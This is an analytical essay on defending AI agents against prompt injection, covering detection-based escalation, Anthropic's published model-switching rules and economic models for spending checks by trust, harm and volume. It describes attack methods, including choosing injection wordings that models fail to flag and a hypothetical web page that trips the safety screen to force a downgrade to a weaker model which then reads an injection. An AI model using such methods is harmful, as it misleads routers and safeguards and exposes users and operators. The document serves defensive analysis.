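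### Waiting for the model to notice an attack

A system could decide whether to escalate based on how the first model responds to hostile text. In one set of agent tests, harm followed in 0.4% of runs where the model pointed out the injected text and in 63% of runs where it didn't. At first glance, this suggests having another model do the task whenever the first doesn't mention an attack.

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated from recorded runs that this rule would escalate between 94% and 98% of tasks, because most of the models almost never mentioned an injection. Using the system would then be nearly the same as using the second model for every task, but it would cost more.

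An attacker can also influence whether the first model notices the attack. Choosing a different published wording cut the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 pointed out the attack from 22.6% to 3.0%, which made the system escalate more. Harm fell by 4.9 to 10.6 points when the options for the second model included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted nearly all the wordings, and rose by 2.3 to 8.9 points when they didn't.

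The calculation assumes that the system can replace the first model's run before any damage occurs, which a real agent may not manage. Even so, a system's detection rate doesn't establish how much harm it prevents. The operator also needs to know how well the replacement model resists the same attack.

### Stronger or weaker?

For some risky requests, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to switch models in opposite directions. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its apps sent flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

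Both choices make sense because the dangers are different. Someone in distress needs a careful answer, which a more capable model is more likely to give. But a more capable model is also more useful to someone trying to break into a computer. In one test, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working attack on part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Sending the request to Opus 4.8 removes most of that extra ability, and an honest user whom the screen flags by mistake still gets help.

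The risk from a hostile document depends on how easily it can mislead the model and what the model can do afterwards. The attack can work even if the model isn't clever, so switching to a less capable model reduces the risk only if that model is harder to mislead or has fewer privileges.

The model a system switches to is sometimes more resistant to injections and sometimes less. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Fable 5 in computer use, so a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 could protect a user from an injection. Switching from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 could expose a user to one, because attacks in coding succeeded more than twelve times as often against Opus 4.8.

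Anthropic now makes both kinds of switch. The rules below come from the Fable help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| What the screen flags | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
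| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, make these switches automatically unless the user turns them off. Developers building their own products on the models get a refusal by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can request an automatic retry, either on the model Anthropic recommends for that category or on up to three models they choose.

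### When a document triggers the switch

The screens check everything the model reads, including web pages and files. Anthropic warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a block. The screens need to check this content because otherwise a user could get around them by putting a forbidden request in a file. But this also means that a stranger who writes a web page may be able to influence which model reads it.

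Suppose Opus 5 is the main model in Claude Code and opens a page directly. The page's author has included a passage that looks like a request to write malware, followed by an unrelated injection. The screen flags the passage, and Claude Code reruns the request on Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8, which did much worse in the coding test, now reads the injection. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches it back.

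Nobody seems to have tested this attack, and it might not work. The page has to trigger the screen, the injection has to succeed against Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Unlike in most studies of forced downgrades, however, the attacker wouldn't need to know anything about a router's internal scores, because Anthropic publishes the topics that cause a switch and the model that takes over.

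The notice may also be easy to miss in automated work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the switches complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. A firm investigating a successful injection would also have to search the logs.

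If a developer has turned on automatic retries, a refused request also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but it also means that any hostile text arriving during that hour reaches a different model. If the replacement model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the refusal, so an attacker can't get a flagged request through to the original model by flooding the replacement.

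Developers worried about hostile documents have better options than the recommended replacement model. They can name a model that has done well in injection tests on the same kind of task, if Anthropic allows it as a substitute. They can also keep the refusal and have the application take away the agent's tools or ask a person to look at the document. Users of Anthropic's apps can get part of this protection by turning off automatic switching, so that a flagged conversation pauses until they decide what to do.

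## Whether checking should follow trust or volume

A stronger model, a second check and two minutes of an accountant's time all cost money, so someone has to decide which inputs get them. According to premise 5, the conclusion of the security argument, that choice should depend on how far the system can trust an input and how much harm an error could do, not on how much input there is or how hard it looks. Simple arithmetic strongly supports this if attackers keep using the same kinds of input. But if they can switch to whichever inputs get the least checking, trust becomes a much poorer guide, though harm remains a good one.

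### Why volume cancels out

Suppose a firm sorts its inputs into classes, such as outside email and its own records. Each class has *n* items, of which a share *q* are attacks, and a successful attack costs *L*. If the firm spends *b* on checking each item, its checks miss an attack with probability *m(b)*. The expected loss is the sum over all classes of

*n × q × L × m(b)*

and the firm wants to make this as small as possible while keeping its total spending, the sum of *n × b*, within a fixed budget.

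Spending a little more on every item in a class costs *n* times the increase, but it also prevents *n* times as much loss. Volume therefore cancels when the firm compares classes. At the best allocation, the last dollar prevents the same loss in every class, which means that

*q × L × (−m′(b))*

is the same for all of them, where *m′(b)* is the rate at which the miss probability changes with spending. Spending per item depends on the attack rate multiplied by the loss. Volume matters only because more items leave less money for each.

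An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Let *m(b)* be *e^(−b)*, so that each extra unit of spending cuts successful attacks to 37% of their previous level, and let each successful attack cost 1. The firm has 10,000 units to spend on 9,000 trusted items, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack, and 1,000 untrusted items, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

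If the firm spends one unit on every item, 90% of the budget goes to the trusted items, and the expected loss is 0.371. The best allocation spends about 0.31 units on each trusted item and 7.2 on each untrusted one, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.0073, a fiftieth as much.

The firm can get most of this benefit without an accurate estimate of the attack rate. If it wrongly believes that only one untrusted item in 10,000 is an attack, it will spend 0.54 and 5.1, and the expected loss will be 0.011. The best spending depends on the logarithm of the attack rate, so a tenfold error changes it by only a couple of units.

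A flood of harmless messages does far more damage. If strangers send 9,000 extra messages, all harmless, the firm has 10,000 untrusted items and the same budget. The best it can do is spend one unit on each untrusted item and nothing on the trusted ones. The expected loss rises to 0.377, slightly more than under equal spending before the flood.

Governments have also divided security money by volume. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set up a fund to help states prepare for terrorism and other emergencies. Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, report that the states shared more than a third of the money equally and the rest by population, regardless of the potential targets in each state. They propose a rule much like the one above, which equalizes the marginal expected loss across targets.

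### What the money buys

The example assumes that checks work equally well on everything. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, showed why that matters in a model of a firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. Spending *z* lowers that probability to *S(z, v)*. The firm maximizes

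*[v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

where *L* is now the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. It should stop spending when another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without that spending. The best amount is often much less. In one of their examples, *L* is $400,000 and half of all attacks succeed, so the expected loss is $200,000, and the firm should spend about $41,000.

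Their other main result, that the most vulnerable information doesn't always warrant the most spending, is harder to reconcile with premise 5. In the second family, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect, and an *L* of $400,000 can justify spending only when *v* is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the sale that monitoring them all isn't worth the cost.

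Money should go where it reduces expected loss most, and low trust only suggests where there is a lot of loss to reduce. If the available checks barely work on what strangers send, a public inbox could have a large expected loss that checking does little to reduce. But in the invented example, the checks would have to be a thousand times less effective on untrusted items than on trusted ones for the first unit of spending to do equal good in both classes. Trust is still a good guide when the difference in attack rates is that large.

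The formula *e^(−b)* is also too optimistic because it assumes the firm can bring the miss probability as close to zero as it likes. Gordon and Loeb make a similar assumption in their main model, although a footnote allows for some risk that no spending can remove. Repeated checks by one language model probably leave some such risk, because the model has the same blind spots on every reading.

If 5% of attacks fool the checking model however often it reads them, the allocation of 0.31 and 7.2 leaves an expected loss of 0.057 instead of 0.0073. Cutting spending on untrusted items from 7.2 to 4 units per item raises the miss rate only from 5.1% to 6.7%. If the firm uses the savings to add a different model that catches half of the remaining attacks, the miss rate falls to 3.4%. The firm could also use the savings to limit what the reader can do, which helps even when every check misses the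 attack.

### When attackers can choose

So far, the attack rates have been fixed, as if attacks were random events like hailstorms. *Nature plays with dice*, a paper on defending a group of sites with limited resources, finds that the best policy changes when the risk comes from an opponent. Instead of concentrating resources on the sites where they have the most impact, as it does against random risks, the policy spreads them out to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

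An attacker who can freely use any class of input will choose the one with the highest *L × m(b)*. The firm's best response is to make that product equal across classes, since otherwise it overprotects some and leaves others exposed. The attack rate *q* no longer affects the calculation, so neither does trust. If the losses are equal, the firm should spend one unit on every item, which is the policy that looked wasteful before. The firm should still spend more where an attack would do more harm. In a class where a successful attack causes 100 times the loss, it should spend 4.6 units more on each item.

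Most firms fall between these two cases. For the same invented budget, the table shows the expected loss if none, half or all of the attacks that would have come through untrusted items move to trusted ones.

| Spending per trusted item | Spending per untrusted item | No attacks move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.065 | 0.259 | 0.453 |
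| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.010 | 0.311 | 0.612 |
| 0.31 | 7.2 | 0.007 | 0.374 | 0.741 |

The allocation that is best against fixed attack rates does worse than equal spending once about half of the attacks move to trusted inputs. Spending 0.8 on trusted items and 2.8 on untrusted ones is a sensible hedge, because it beats equal spending unless nearly 80% of the attacks move. A firm that doesn't know how easily its attackers can adapt therefore has a good reason to keep checking trusted inputs, even if it has never found an attack among them.

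Trust becomes useful again if the trusted channel is expensive to enter. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker, and getting into the trusted channel costs 0.3, perhaps because the attacker must take over a supplier's mailbox. The firm can then accept a miss probability 0.3 higher for trusted items without attracting attackers to them. It should spend about 0.87 on each trusted item and 2.1 on each untrusted one. An attack then succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 37% under equal spending.

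Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, work out when an attacker would give up altogether. They extend the Gordon–Loeb model to an attacker who can make any number of independent attempts, each costing *c*, in the hope of gaining *G*. The attacker stops when the chance of success per attempt is no higher than

*1 − e^(−c/G)*

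which is close to *c/G* when the cost is small compared with the gain. In one of their examples, where a breach would cost the defender 10 units, it takes 6.88 units of spending to make attacks unprofitable. The Gordon–Loeb formula with the same values recommends only about 1.7. Ebel and Mitra conclude that models without a reacting attacker generally recommend too little spending.

If emailing a forged invoice costs a fraudster one cent and could earn $10,000, the attempts are worthwhile unless fewer than one in a million succeed. No published test suggests that a language model can be that reliable. If each attempt instead requires a newly hijacked mailbox that costs $500, the break-even success rate rises to about 5%, and keeping fraud below that rate is achievable. How much weight a "trusted supplier" label deserves therefore depends on how much a criminal must spend to acquire it.

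### What airports learned

Airports have faced the same choice for decades. According to slides by Jacobson (2012), US airports screened all passengers alike from the 1970s until 1998, on the reasoning that any passenger could pose a threat. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) later introduced programmes such as PreCheck, in which passengers undergo a background check in return for faster screening.

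*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2016) describes a passenger screening system that Brown, Sinha and colleagues were developing with the TSA. The system would have taken into account both each passenger's risk level and how attractive a target each flight was. The paper models screening as a game in which the screener commits to a randomized policy and the attacker studies it before choosing a flight, a time and a weapon.

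The TSA assigns risk levels, so an attacker can't freely choose one. The screener therefore prepares for the worst choice open to each type of attacker, weighted by how likely that type is. Trust can then still guide screening even when the attacker knows the policy. But an email address that a firm trusts because it has paid the sender before is a much weaker barrier than a government background check.

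Attackers can also choose when to act. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an attacker who arrives when a checkpoint is busy with low-risk passengers. A fraudster could similarly send an invoice at the end of the month, when the firm has the most to process.

Critics of risk-based screening doubt that its labels stay reliable against an intelligent opponent. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) examined CAPS, a system that US airports used to pick passengers for a thorough search. It picked some because their data matched a secret profile and others at random. Passengers could tell when they had been picked, so a terrorist group could send its members on harmless trips until it found one whom the system consistently passed over.

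Chakrabarti and Strauss supposed that an airport could search 8% of passengers thoroughly, and that a thorough search caught 75% of attackers and the ordinary check 25%. If the airport picked all 8% at random, it would catch 29% of attackers. If it picked 6% by profile and 2% at random, it would catch 26% of those who had learned to avoid the profile. In their simulations, the profiling system CAPS did worse than random selection once an attacker had made four trips without being searched thoroughly.

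This is a good argument against relying on a profile, but the same formula shows how much a profile can help. If the profile picked out half of attackers, the airport would catch 51% of them. The airport therefore risks losing three percentage points for a possible gain of 22. The detection rates are assumptions, so the exact figures mean little. The possible loss is small because everyone still goes through the ordinary check and the airport searched only 6% of passengers by profile. A firm that nearly stopped checking its trusted inputs could lose much more.

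Checks are also easier to probe by email than by taking flights. A fraudster can send small, harmless invoices from several addresses and see which ones the firm pays without question. Random checks make this less useful, because a fraudster whose invoice gets through today still can't reliably predict whether the next one will.

Chakrabarti and Strauss preferred to improve the ordinary check, the only one that 92% of passengers get under the random system. Raising that check's detection rate from 25% to 40% would let the system catch 43% of attackers. Whether the improvement is the best use of the money depends on its cost. For AI systems, a new version of a cheap model can improve the check at no extra charge, as Haiku 5.5 did for anyone using Haiku 4.5.

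A different criticism applies even if the labels are accurate and nobody adapts. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press considers a screener looking for one attacker among *N* people. The screener repeatedly picks people at random, with any probabilities it chooses, but doesn't remember whom it has already cleared. If person *j* is the attacker with probability *pⱼ* and the screener picks them with probability *sⱼ* on each check, the average number of checks needed is the sum of *pⱼ/sⱼ* over all *N* people.

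Screening people in proportion to their risk makes every term in the sum for the expected number of checks equal to 1, so the screener needs *N* checks on average, the same as when picking everyone with equal probability. Profiling this way saves no checks because the screener keeps searching the same innocent people. The best policy is to screen in proportion to the square root of the risk. For the 10,000 items in the invented example, this would take about 1,640 checks on average to find an attack, compared with 10,000 under either of the other policies. The square-root rule would check an untrusted item 32 times as often as a trusted one, although the risk is a thousand times as high.

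A computer system can avoid most of this waste by keeping records, since it doesn't need to recheck a web page that hasn't changed since the last check. Press notes that a screener who could check each person once, in order of risk, would do even better.

### Wrong and outdated labels

A trust label can be wrong from the start, as with a forwarded document or a summary of an untrusted page. It can also go out of date, for example if a safe supplier later loses control of its mailbox.

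Small errors of this kind add a lot to the expected loss when the amount of checking depends heavily on trust. If the firm in the example labels ten of its 1,000 untrusted items as trusted, each of the ten gets 0.31 units of checking instead of 7.2. The expected loss doubles, from 0.0073 to about 0.0147, even if no attacker caused the mistake. If every item got the same amount of checking, the same error would have no effect.

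A firm can limit the damage by letting trust labels expire and by checking new requests from old contacts before trusting them. It can also label particular facts as trusted, instead of senders. For example, a supplier's known account number remains trustworthy even after someone hijacks the supplier's email, but the firm shouldn't trust a message asking to replace that number just because it trusts the supplier.

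### False alarms and who gets them

More checking also means more false alarms. Suppose each unit of spending pays for one pass of a check that wrongly flags 1% of honest items. Equal spending produces about 100 false alarms per 10,000 items. Spending 0.31 units on each trusted item and 7.2 on each untrusted item produces about 98, but 70 of them fall on the 1,000 untrusted items. An honest message from an untrusted source then has a 7% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 0.3% for one from a trusted source.

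If those strangers are new suppliers, the firm will often annoy the people it wants to start doing business with. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) make the related point that an AI system's average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users.

False alarms grow with the number of items. Volume would still cancel if each alarm had a fixed cost, because the firm could add that cost to the price of checking an item. But the same few people usually deal with all the alarms, and when there are too many, they fall behind or start to approve things without looking. Abbas and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and that a system close to its computing limit may switch off a check when requests surge. In both cases, a high volume of one kind of input weakens the checking of every other kind.

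### Checking the action instead of the text

A fraudster can choose an invoice's wording, arrival time and, with some effort, sender. But to steal money, the fraudster usually needs the firm to pay an account it hasn't paid before. The firm could therefore do most of its checking at the point of payment.

If 100 of its 10,000 invoices ask for payment to a new account, the firm could spend 100 units on each, which might be enough for an employee to phone the supplier on a number already on file. The call catches a false account number whether the cause was a forged invoice, a hijacked mailbox, an outdated trust label, or a digit that Haiku misread. An attacker can't avoid the call by switching channels, because every channel leads to the same payment.

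This approach has gaps. A new supplier has no number on file, and a supplier with a known account can still charge too much. The espresso shopper's case has nothing equivalent to the payment, because the bad recommendation is itself the harm. For systems that mainly provide information, someone still has to check the text or compare it with other sources.

*RADE* puts this kind of reasoning into a general formula. The name stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. Abbas and colleagues propose that operators compare whole systems, including their checks and human reviewers, by

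*value of correct results − λ × (computing + retries + human review + expected cost of failures)*

where λ converts costs into the same units as value. They want routers to consider how bad a wrong answer would be as well as how likely it is. For a customer service system that can take actions, they recommend separating the writing of text from the authority to act. An assistant might draft the explanation for a refund, for example, but not issue the refund without a separate check.

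Some harms, such as a severe medical error, can't sensibly be given a price. Abbas and colleagues leave these out of the formula and set a maximum probability for each one, which no score is good enough to excuse exceeding. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a paper on airport queues, similarly sets a hard limit on risk and then minimizes delay. Its authors find this more natural than deciding how many minutes of waiting are worth a given increase in the risk of an attack.

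If the firm fixes a limit on risk instead of a budget, a rise in volume increases total spending rather than weakening the checks. Suppose the firm insists that no more than one untrusted item in 100,000 leads to a successful attack. If one item in a thousand is an attack, the checks may miss only 1% of attacks, which takes 4.6 units of spending per item. That comes to 4,600 units for 1,000 items and 46,000 for 10,000. If the firm can't afford this, it has to turn work away or accept more risk than its limit allows.

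*RADE* supports the half of premise 5 that concerns harm but says much less about trust. It mentions poisoned documents and calls for tests that include attacks, yet its formula has no term for who wrote an input. The formula's failure probabilities are averages over the requests a system receives, so they would be misleading if attackers changed their methods. The proposal is also conceptual, with no experiments, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and routers it depends on can fail when conditions change.

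### The case for checking everything equally

Honest mistakes are the best reason to spread checking evenly, because they happen in every class of input and nobody chooses where. Suppose a model misreads 1% of all items in the example, each mistake does a tenth as much harm as a successful attack, and the same checks catch both. The best allocation is then close to equal, with 0.93 units for each trusted item and 1.6 for each untrusted one. If a mistake does only a hundredth as much harm as an attack, the best allocation is 0.76 units for each trusted item and 3.1 for each untrusted one.

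Many firms are probably closer to these cases than to the original example, because errors are common and attacks are rare. If the model makes most of its mistakes on complicated ledgers, those ledgers deserve extra checking even though no outsider has touched them. How hard an input looks can therefore matter, and Premise 5 is too strong in excluding it.

Equal checking is also simple. It needs no labels that someone could forge or forget to update, and an attacker gains nothing by learning the policy.

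Falling prices have also made it more affordable. The firm with 10,000 invoices a month pays $15 for its cascade and would pay $100 for Opus to read everything. If one invoice a month is a $5,000 fraud, the extra $85 is worth paying as long as Opus cuts the fraudster's chance of success by at least 1.7 percentage points. The gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark was about six points, although that test allowed 15 attempts and used different kinds of attack. For a firm like this, working out which invoices to trust might cost more than having Opus read them all.

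The same policy would be expensive for a shopping assistant. Each comparison of forty pages would cost 40 cents instead of less than five, so a million comparisons would cost $400,000 instead of under $50,000. A bad recommendation usually costs the shopper far less than a stolen payment costs the firm.

Human review hasn't become cheaper in the same way. At two minutes per invoice, an accountant would need more than 330 hours a month to look at all 10,000. Even a firm that can afford to have its best model read every invoice has to choose which ones a person sees. A request to pay a large sum into a new account is a better reason to choose an invoice than its length or difficulty.
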